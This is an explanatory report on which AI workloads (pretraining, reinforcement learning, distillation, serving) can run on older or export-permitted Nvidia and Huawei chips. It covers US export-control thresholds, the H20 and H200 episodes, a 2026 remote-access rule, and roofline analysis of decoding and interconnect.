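# Which AI Workloads Can Run on Older or Export-Permitted Chips

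## Four AI workloads and the chips that run them

An accelerator is a chip built for matrix arithmetic, which makes up nearly all the computation in training and running AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative. Developers connect thousands of accelerators, and the number and quality they can get limit how large a model they can train and how many people can use it.

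In October 2022 the United States banned the export to China of accelerators at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, as McGuire recounts in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese companies have since used older chips, chips that Nvidia redesigned to fit the rules, and Huawei's chips. A war or disaster that stopped chip production in Taiwan would put other countries in a similar position, with only the chips they already own. How much a developer would lose from such a cutoff depends on the workload, because AI workloads differ in which properties of a chip they use most.

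Three of the five chip properties that matter here are arithmetic speed, memory size and memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second, which makers quote in trillions (TFLOPS). Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so it doesn't fit on one Nvidia H100, which holds 80 GB. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. An H100 can read through its whole memory about forty times a second. This limits how fast a model can generate text, because it has to reread its weights at every step of output.

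Interconnect means the links between chips. Nvidia's chips communicate over a fast link called NVLink within a server and over a slower network between servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the servers of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, NVLink carries 200 GB/s in each direction and the network card carries 50 GB/s. The last property is the set of number formats that the arithmetic units accept. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits for each value, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Halving the bits halves the memory a model needs, and a chip with circuits for the narrower format also does its arithmetic about twice as fast. Narrower formats usually cause more calculation errors, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

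### The workloads

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It uses a very large amount of text to produce a set of weights that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). All the chips in the cluster work on the same model and must keep exchanging their corrections to its weights, so the cluster has to work as one machine. According to *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a training run takes weeks or months of continuous operation. One failed device can force the operators to return to the last saved copy and repeat a good deal of work.

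Reinforcement learning trains an existing model on problems whose answers can be scored, changing its weights so that it gets better at problems of that kind. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. First, the model generates several answers to each problem, known as rollouts. A scorer then grades them. For code, the scorer may be a program that runs tests on ordinary processors; for other tasks, it may be a second model. Finally, a policy update changes the weights based on the scores, and the cycle begins again. A run has no natural end, so developers stop when the scores level off or the budget runs out. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

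In distillation, developers train one model (the student, usually smaller) on the answers a stronger model (the teacher) gives to prompts. Chips are needed first to generate the answers and then to train the student on them. This training run is much shorter than pretraining because it uses far less text. If the developer uses another company's model as the teacher over the internet, the answers are generated on someone else's chips.

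Serving means running a finished model for its users without changing its weights. In the prefill phase, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase, it writes the answer token by token, and for each new token it rereads stored data about the earlier ones (the KV cache). A request may take seconds, or much longer when the model works through a task as an agent, and serving continues for as long as the developer offers the model. Because users' requests are independent of one another, an operator can spread them over many small groups of chips with no fast link between the groups, which is impossible for a single pretraining run.

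These categories overlap because generating rollouts and collecting a teacher's answers are both much the same work as serving. That is why Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

### Older chips and export chips

Chips can be worse in different ways, and discussions of chip supply often cause confusion by treating them as one category. An older chip is weaker than a new one all round. Between the V100 of 2017 and the B200 of 2024, Nvidia raised 16-bit arithmetic speed 18-fold, memory bandwidth about ninefold and link speed sixfold, and each generation in between supported number formats that the previous one did not. But older chips can remain in use after newer ones arrive. IFP, a Washington think tank, found in December 2025 that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation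 of the H100 and H200. It estimates that a generation is used to train frontier models for about four years, though it expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases new designs almost yearly.

Nvidia made the H800 and H20 by taking a current Hopper design and cutting the properties that US rules measured at the time. On the H800, it cut NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s and also reduced 64-bit arithmetic speed, which matters for scientific computing but hardly at all for AI. After the rules changed, Nvidia released the H20, which has full NVLink speed and 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, written shortly before mass production, said that one of the new China-specific chips would run language models over 20% faster than an H100. That figure is close to the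 H20's bandwidth advantage, so the claim seems to be based on the specifications, and it can hold only for work limited by memory bandwidth.

Which of the two export chips is better depends on the workload. Yan and colleagues compared them directly, at rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20. Generating rollouts cost about 2.7 times as much per token on the H800, while the training step cost about 3.1 times as much on the H20. Their models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, but each chip was cheaper for the workload its specifications would suggest.

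A chip can also belong to both groups. The H200 is a full-strength chip from an older generation, and in December 2025 the US administration announced plans to allow its sale to China.

All the arithmetic speeds below are peaks for 16-bit formats, the only width that every Nvidia chip here supports. The V100's figures come from NVIDIA (2019), the A100's from NVIDIA's datasheet, and the H100's and H200's from its product pages. The product pages list speeds with sparsity, in which the chip skips weights set to zero; halving them gives the ordinary speed. ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists the formats of the V100 and A100. The B200's speed and memory come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The B200's link speed and the Ascend 910C's figures come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn’t about to leap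 ahead of the West on compute*. The H20's figures come from a trade-press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

The H800 has two rows because Nvidia sold it both as a module for eight-chip servers and as a plug-in PCIe card. Zhao and colleagues give only the two specifications that Nvidia cut for the module, so the rest of its row uses the H100's figures. The card's figures come from Lenovo Press. The card is slower than the module for reasons unrelated to export law. Nvidia's V100 card was also slower than the V100 module.

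| Chip (year) | Arithmetic speed, TFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Chip-to-chip link, GB/s | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 module (2017) | 125 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 | FP16 |
| A100 module (2020) | 312 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 | FP16, BF16, TF32, INT8 |
| H100 module (2022) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | as A100, plus FP8 |
| H800 module (2023) | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 | as H100 |
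| H800 PCIe card (2023) | 756 | 80 | 2,000 | 400 | as H100 |
| H20 (2024) | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | FP16, TF32, FP8 |
| H200 module (2024) | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | as H100 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 192 | 8,000 | 1,800 | as H100, plus FP4 |
| Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 | 128 | 3,200 | 540 | FP16; no FP4 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | below 752 | – | at most 4,800 | – | – |

The figures in the last row are upper limits. McGuire reports that both versions of the Ascend 950 have lower total processing performance than the 910C. This US export measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the operation. He adds that Huawei planned no chip with more memory bandwidth than the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027. NVLink speeds count both directions, so the H800's 400 GB/s is 200 GB/s each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160 GB/s.

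Peak speeds also overstate the actual performance of some chips more than others. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 700 to 750 TFLOPS in BF16, compared with a rated peak of 989. They also cite DeepSeek's finding that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated peak is 76% of the H100's.

### Three senses of "can run"

The claim that a chip can run a workload may mean any of three things. The first is that the weights and working data fit in the combined memory of the linked chips. The second is that the job finishes soon enough to be useful. A pretraining run that takes three months on H100s would take about two years on the same number of V100s, if both reached the same share of their peak speed, and the model would probably be obsolete by then. The third is that the cost per token, for hardware and electricity together, is competitive with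 what others pay on newer chips.

A workload can fit easily on older chips and still cost too much to run. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which now sell for about $60 each, ran it for a year, and tested it on two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The larger, with 70 billion weights, is too big for one 16 GB V100 but fits on sixteen. Each chip ran a few of the model's layers and passed its results to the next, which requires only about 3 GB/s between chips. With long prompts and short answers, sixteen V100s processed 189 tokens a second and the full cluster 1,512, while eight H100s processed 19,885. Over three years at US electricity prices, the V100s cost $0.26 per million tokens and the H100s $0.09. Electricity made up $0.20 of the V100s' cost, so they would have cost more than the H100s even if the chips had been free.

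The relative cost of the two chips depends on the workload and the location. At Chinese industrial electricity prices, which are less than half of American ones, the gap on long prompts narrowed to $0.12 against $0.08. With short prompts and long answers, the two chips cost about the same in the United States, at $0.15 for the V100s and $0.16 for the H100s. This tie may be misleading, because the V100 figure counts only $7,680 of GPUs in a system that costs about $22,000 to build. Including the rest would raise the figure to roughly $0.21. The H100 price also leaves out the surrounding hardware, but including it would make a smaller proportional difference because the GPUs alone cost $148,000. On the smaller model, with 8 billion weights, the V100s were several times cheaper than an H100 at processing long prompts and more than twice as expensive at generating long answers.

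Cost also depends more than fit or speed on the kind of cutoff. If export law keeps new chips from one country, its developers must compete on cost with rivals who still have them, unless a government covers the difference. If a disaster stops production for everyone, developers face no cheaper newcomers, so what matters is whether the job fits on the chips they have and how long it takes.

A common claim is that a cutoff from leading-edge chips, the newest generation on sale, would constrain pretraining far more than the training and deployment of reasoning models. The H20 makes this plausible, since Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed deeply but kept the memory bandwidth needed to generate tokens. But every reasoning model begins as a pretrained one, and a policy update is itself a training step, which the H20 did badly. It is therefore unclear whether a cutoff would hurt pretraining most,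 and whether pretraining would suffer in memory, in time or only in cost.

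## What US export limits measure and which chips pass

US export limits on accelerators depend mainly on arithmetic speed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines the controlled chips in an entry called 3A090. The bureau has rewritten that entry since 2022, and Nvidia has redesigned its chips to comply, so the best chip a Chinese company could legally buy was different in each of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

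### Total processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the entry. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets already count each step as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet speed times the bit length.

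The H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The result is the same in FP8, where the chip is twice as fast but each number has half as many bits. The H200 also has a TPP of 15,824, although its memory bandwidth is 43% higher, because TPP doesn't include memory. The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic die in square millimeters. The H100 and H20 use the same 814 mm² die design, but the H100 has a density of 19.4 and the H20 has a density of 2.9. Nvidia made the H20 slower by disabling many of the die's arithmetic units. The disabled units still count toward the area, so the chip's density fell along with its TPP.

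Without a density test, a buyer could get around a TPP limit by linking many small, efficient chips that each stay below it. Under 3A090, a chip needs a license for China if it matches any row of this table:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

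The rules for "b" chips are less strict. If the chips are meant for data centers, an exporter may be able to use an exception and notify the bureau instead of applying for a full license. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, are exempt from the whole table unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

The next table applies these lines to some of Nvidia's chips, using the company's published die areas and the 16-bit speeds given earlier.

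| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 module | 2,000 | 2.5 | below every line |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | over a.1 and a.2 |
| H100, H800 module, H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | over a.1 and a.2 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | below every line |

The H20 is 32 points, or 1.3%, below the 2,400 limit and 9% below the density limit of 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed it to be about as fast as the rule allowed.

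Because the entry has several TPP thresholds, people can describe the same chip as exceeding "the limit" by very different amounts. IFP puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the TPP thresholds. That matches the 1,600 threshold, since their TPP of 15,824 is 9.9 times as high, but it is only 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. A better comparison for a chip of this size is 2,400, the lowest threshold it can cross, and the H200's TPP is 6.6 times that. The 1,600 threshold is not the lowest for such a chip because a TPP of 1,600 on an 814 mm² die gives a density of about 2, which is too low for either row that starts at 1,600.

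### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an arithmetic measure almost identical to TPP and could also exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, not counting its memory. The A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and exactly 600 GB/s. A chip below the 600 GB/s threshold could be exported to China however fast its arithmetic was.

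Nvidia therefore cut the link speed to 400 GB/s on the H800 and on the A800, a version of the A100. The H800 module kept the H100's full TPP, so for part of 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with three times the arithmetic speed of the A100, the chip the rule was written to block.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap on November 17, 2023. It replaced the old thresholds, including the one for interconnect, with the TPP and density thresholds. The bureau told commenters that the new text would also simplify the calculations. Under a "presumption of denial", the bureau would normally refuse licenses to export the most capable chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operated.

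The H800 now failed by a wide margin, and slow chip-to-chip links no longer helped a chip pass. For the H20, Nvidia instead reduced arithmetic speed and kept the links and memory fast, because the new limits covered neither.

These rules stop new sales but let buyers keep chips already delivered, so a buyer who expects a ban has reason to stock up. The bureau gave this as a reason for acting quickly in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. After H800 sales ended, Chinese developers could keep using the ones they already owned, which is why results from H800 clusters kept appearing long after 2023.

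### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind these accelerators use, consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic die. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added HBM to 3A090 as a separate item in December of that year. The control covers stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter, and exporting them to China requires a license unless an exception applies.

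The HBM control covers memory sold separately, but not memory already packaged with a processor. For the next few months, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 with 96 GB of HBM, while Huawei could not buy similar stacks for its Ascend chips. The control targets Chinese chipmakers more than Chinese users of American chips. IFP considers HBM and advanced logic dies the two components that hold back Chinese production. It estimated that China would make 1–4% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026.

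### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20 after all. Nvidia said in an April 15 securities filing that officials had told it that it now needed a license to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

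The terms covered memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 rule had not restricted. The filing gave no figures in GB/s, so the H20's specifications served as the limit. The TPP and density thresholds did not change, and the H20 was still below all of them.

The administration reversed itself that summer, and Nvidia announced in July that officials had promised to grant the licenses, but few sales followed. By December, according to IFP, the government had approved only limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, out of $57 billion in total revenue, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. The company attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger competition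 in China.

### The H200 rule and Beijing's import limits

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee, the law firm Pillsbury reports. A month earlier, the administration had decided against exporting a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. The H200 still needs a license, but the bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. Total DRAM bandwidth is the chip's memory bandwidth, including both HBM and any ordinary memory outside the package. The H200 is well within both limits, at 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s. The bureau seems to have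 set them to fit the MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s.

A published rule now limits an accelerator's memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic performance. It does not limit memory size or the links between chips, although applicants must report both.

The other conditions restrict how many chips can be sold, and to whom:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
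- The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since that product's launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- Buyers must screen their remote users and keep the chips from military users.

The volume cap could tighten over time. It is based only on American sales of the same product, and American customers are moving to newer chips, so the number of H200s that China may buy should grow more slowly each year. None of the conditions limits a civilian buyer to particular workloads, so a licensed company may use its H200s for pretraining or serving.

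The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the bureau would still normally refuse a shipment directly from Taiwan to China. The chips therefore pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China was reluctant to let the chips in. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the H200. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

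Larger deliveries began that summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report from August, reported deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. China was granting import licenses case by case. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

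Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, announced the halt on November 17 without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

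AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import to the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared the US controls. The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If all 600,000 had been sold that quarter, they would have cost at most $4,000 each, whereas Cao and colleagues used a price of $18,500 for the older H100. Most of the chips were probably sold in another quarter, or else the count is too high. Either way, Chinese policy did more than the American ceilings to limit the number of H200s in mainland data centers in 2026. The halt still appeared to be in force in early December.

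### Remote access since November 2026

The rules described so far control where a chip goes and who owns it, but a developer can also rent chips in another country over the internet. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needs a license for advanced chips even outside China, but this requirement did not cover renting them from a foreign owner. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provided Chinese customers with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American authorities also suspect the company of diverting chips to China.

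A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's text, which is more specific about the workload. The rule aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI is the administration's term for AI.

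According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. For comparison, DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million.

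A data center that already has the chips also needs a license when it starts serving such customers above the threshold. Data centers that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned buyers are exempt from that requirement. The remote-access control does not cover HBM sold separately.

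The threshold is likely to restrict pretraining more than serving. It applies to each data center, or to a group of "linked" data centers that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator can't split a large pretraining run among unconnected sites, but a Chinese company could in principle serve its users from several of them by renting capacity below the threshold at each, if it met the other license requirements.

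Since the threshold counts only arithmetic, it also favors chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. At 12,000,000 TPP, a data center of H200s would have about 37% more total memory bandwidth than one of B200s. A Chinese customer limited by this rule might therefore do better with the older H200 for work that depends on memory bandwidth.

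## Compute, memory bandwidth, interconnect and number formats

Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a workload on a particular chip. The model uses the chip's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, both taken from its datasheet, and the workload's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the workload performs for each byte it moves from memory.

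Attainable speed = the lesser of peak arithmetic speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, derives the formula from two times. The time for arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the chip's peak speed, and the time for moving data is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A chip can usually do both at once, so the job takes about as long as the slower of the two. Even with no overlap, it would take at most twice that long.

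Arithmetic and memory transfer take equal time when a workload's intensity equals the chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, a ratio called the ridge point. The ridge point is 148 TFLOPS ÷ 4 TB/s = 37 operations per byte for the H20, and 989 TFLOPS ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295, for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of workloads below the ridge point, and peak arithmetic speed limits those above it.

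This table gives the ridge points in 16-bit formats, followed by the attainable speeds in TFLOPS at three intensities.

| Chip | Ridge point | At 10 operations per byte | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 module | 139 | 9 | 90 | 125 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 153 | 20 | 204 | 312 |
| H100 and H800 modules | 295 | 34 | 335 | 989 |
| H800 PCIe card | 378 | 20 | 200 | 756 |
| H20 | 37 | 40 | 148 | 148 |
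| H200 | 206 | 48 | 480 | 989 |
| B200 | 281 | 80 | 800 | 2,250 |
| Ascend 910C | 235 | 32 | 320 | 752 |

The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it is faster on workloads that do few operations per byte of data moved. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 operations per byte, where both chips reach 148 TFLOPS, the H20's maximum. The A100 overtakes it at about 73. A Chinese company that bought A100s before October 2022 therefore owns chips about twice as fast as the H20 for workloads that do many operations per byte.

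A low ridge point makes a chip's arithmetic units easy to keep busy, but it doesn't make the chip fast. The V100's ridge point is less than half the H100's, but the H100 is faster at every arithmetic intensity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that arithmetic speed grew faster than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100, so more of decoding became bandwidth-limited. The H200's faster memory partly reversed this rise in the ridge point.

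The same operation can be memory-limited on one GPU and arithmetic-limited on another because ridge points differ so much. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), which presents a simulator for predicting performance across GPU generations, gives this as one reason such predictions are hard.

### Decoding and batch size

For each token, a chip uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A BF16 weight takes up two bytes, so decoding for a single user means two operations for every two bytes read, an intensity of 1. If the chip decodes for B users at once, it reads each weight once and uses it B times, which makes 2B operations for every two bytes, an intensity of B.

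This is an approximation because the chip must also read the tokens' own data and write the results. For a weight matrix with D rows and F columns, the full formula is:

Intensity = 2BDF ÷ (2DF + 2BD + 2BF)

When B is small compared with D and F, the 2DF term accounts for most of the bytes, so arithmetic intensity is close to B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the exact formula puts the H100's ridge point at a batch of about 345, rather than the 295 this approximation gives. The H20's threshold rises only from 37 to 38.

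The ridge point is therefore also close to the batch size at which decoding changes from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited. For example, a model with 14 billion weights occupies 28 GB in BF16, which an H20 can read in 7.0 milliseconds and an H100 in 8.4. The table counts only the weights and assumes that both chips reach their datasheet speeds.

| Batch size | H20, ms per step | H20, tokens per second | H100, ms per step | H100, tokens per second |
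|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 143 | 8.4 | 120 |
| 37 | 7.0 | 5,300 | 8.4 | 4,400 |
| 128 | 24.2 | 5,300 | 8.4 | 15,300 |
| 295 | 55.8 | 5,300 | 8.4 | 35,300 |

A chip can take on more users without slowing down until it reaches its threshold. Past 37 users, the H20's total output stops growing, and every additional user makes the others wait longer. The H100 can keep adding users until about 295, when it produces 6.7 times as many tokens as the H20.

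The H20 can still be the cheaper chip at batches well above 37. At the rental prices that Yan and colleagues used, it would produce cheaper tokens than an H800 up to a batch of about 126. The H800 would match the H100 here. For small batches, the H20's modeled cost advantage is 3.4-fold, somewhat more than the 2.7-fold advantage they measured.

Prefill and training have much higher intensities because the chip processes many tokens of known text at once. Intensity rises with the total number of tokens, whether or not they come from the same text. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens on 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU. With matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, the intensity would be about 3,300, which is 11 times the H100's ridge point and 89 times the H20's. Even with a single prompt of 1,000 tokens, the intensity exceeds every ridge point in the table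 above. The H20's extra bandwidth doesn't speed up this kind of work.

### What the batch-size estimate leaves out

Chips can fall much further short of their datasheet speeds than in the H100 tests mentioned earlier, especially when the matrices are small. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared the H100 with the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip with less than half the memory bandwidth, on decoding that stored weights in BF16 and computed in 32-bit numbers. The L40S was at least as fast as the H100 on four of five kinds of layer, and neither chip came near its roofline. The H100 was faster only on the model's last layer, which has 128,256 outputs and was the only layer wide enough to fill all the chip's arithmetic units.

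The estimate also leaves out the KV cache. Each request has its own cache, so the chip can't read one cache and reuse it for the whole batch. *Transformer Inference*, a set of technical notes, gives the example of a model with 18.4 billion weights whose cache takes 262 kB per token. A single request with 128,000 tokens of context would need 33.5 GB of cache, nearly twice the size of the model at one byte per weight.

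Adding users therefore raises the intensity only up to a ceiling. In a very large batch, almost all the memory traffic is cache, so doubling the batch doubles both the operations and the bytes. The ceiling falls as the context grows. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculated it for two looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times. The ridge points of the two GPUs considered were 5 to 22 times higher than the ceilings. A large enough batch could have made decoding arithmetic-limited only with contexts shorter than about 200 tokens.

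Whether this favors the H20 depends on how a model's attention works. Attention is the part of each layer that reads the KV cache, and in its original form it performs about one operation per byte read. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data about each earlier token into one record that 128 attention heads share. In BF16, each layer reads 1,152 bytes per earlier token and performs about 278,500 operations on them, or 242 per byte. That is slightly below the H800's ridge point of 295 but far above the ridge point of 31 for the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 GB of faster memory.

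In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) tested this attention calculation on both chips with 128 requests of 8,192 tokens each. The H800 processed 261,300 tokens per second in one layer and the H20-3e processed 47,400, which made the H800 5.5 times as fast at a decoding task despite its lower memory bandwidth. Both chips reached about 73–74% of the speed the roofline model predicts, so the model's prediction of their relative speeds was almost exactly right.

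Meng and Pan also tested a version that caches more data per token and computes less. It reads 5,120 bytes per earlier token at an intensity of 16, which is below both chips' ridge points. With this version, the H20-3e handled 100,600 tokens per second and the H800 74,700. When each chip ran its better version, the H800 was still 2.6 times faster. But when they gave each chip an eighth of the attention heads, as if eight chips were sharing the work, the version that caches more data was best on both. The H20-3e handled 742,000 tokens per second and the H800 558,200, not counting communication between chips.

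Running DeepSeek's existing model this way requires changing its weights. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 without further training, and its average score on eight tasks barely changed, from 77.84% to 77.79%. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05, so the conversion did some damage that the task scores didn't show.

The estimate also changes for a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. In a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read almost all the weights, but the operations per token are still those of a much smaller model.

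The intensity is then about B × 49 ÷ 1,600, and the batch size needed to reach the ridge point is 33 times higher. In BF16, a model with these proportions would need to process about 1,200 tokens at once to reach it on H20s and 9,600 on H100s. These are averages over the whole model, and the layers that every token uses reach the ridge point at smaller batch sizes. The H20's low ridge point helps here, because 1,200 simultaneous tokens are much easier to collect than 9,600.

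### Links between chips

To collect so many tokens, operators put different experts on different chips. Each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and gets the results back. The transfer adds no time if it finishes while the chips are processing other tokens.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for this. Let h be the number of values that represent a token and d the inner width of an expert, which is 3,072 in V4-Pro. An expert has three matrices of h × d weights. With two operations per weight, one token passing through one expert requires 6hd operations. The token travels to the expert in FP8, taking h bytes, and the result returns in BF16, taking 2h bytes. If C is the chip's arithmetic speed and B is now the bandwidth of its link, the transfer is hidden when:

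3h ÷ B ≤ 6hd ÷ C, or C ÷ B ≤ 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

Under this condition, each GB/s of link bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic. The number of tokens doesn't matter, because arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to it. Wider experts can therefore make up for a slow link but a larger batch can't, even though it can make up for slow memory. Similarly, in How To Scale Your Model's example of two chips sharing one matrix multiplication, the transfer is hidden only if the matrix is wide enough.

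DeepSeek doesn't specify whether B is the bandwidth in one direction or both. If the work is spread evenly, B should be the bandwidth in one direction. For each token a chip processes for another chip, it receives h bytes and returns 2h bytes. It also sends h bytes and receives 2h bytes for one of its own tokens that another chip processes, so the total is 3h bytes in each direction.

The H100 and H800 have a peak FP8 speed of 1,979 TFLOPS, and the H20 has 296. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* confirms that NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way on the H100. NVLink also carries 450 GB/s each way on the H20, but only 200 GB/s each way on the H800. The network link in the table carries 50 GB/s for each chip.

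| Chip | C ÷ B inside a server | C ÷ B over the network | One-way bandwidth needed to hide the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,398 (hidden) | 39,580 (not hidden) | 322 GB/s |
| H800 | 9,895 (not hidden) | 39,580 (not hidden) | 322 GB/s |
| H20 | 658 (hidden) | 5,920 (just hidden) | 48 GB/s |

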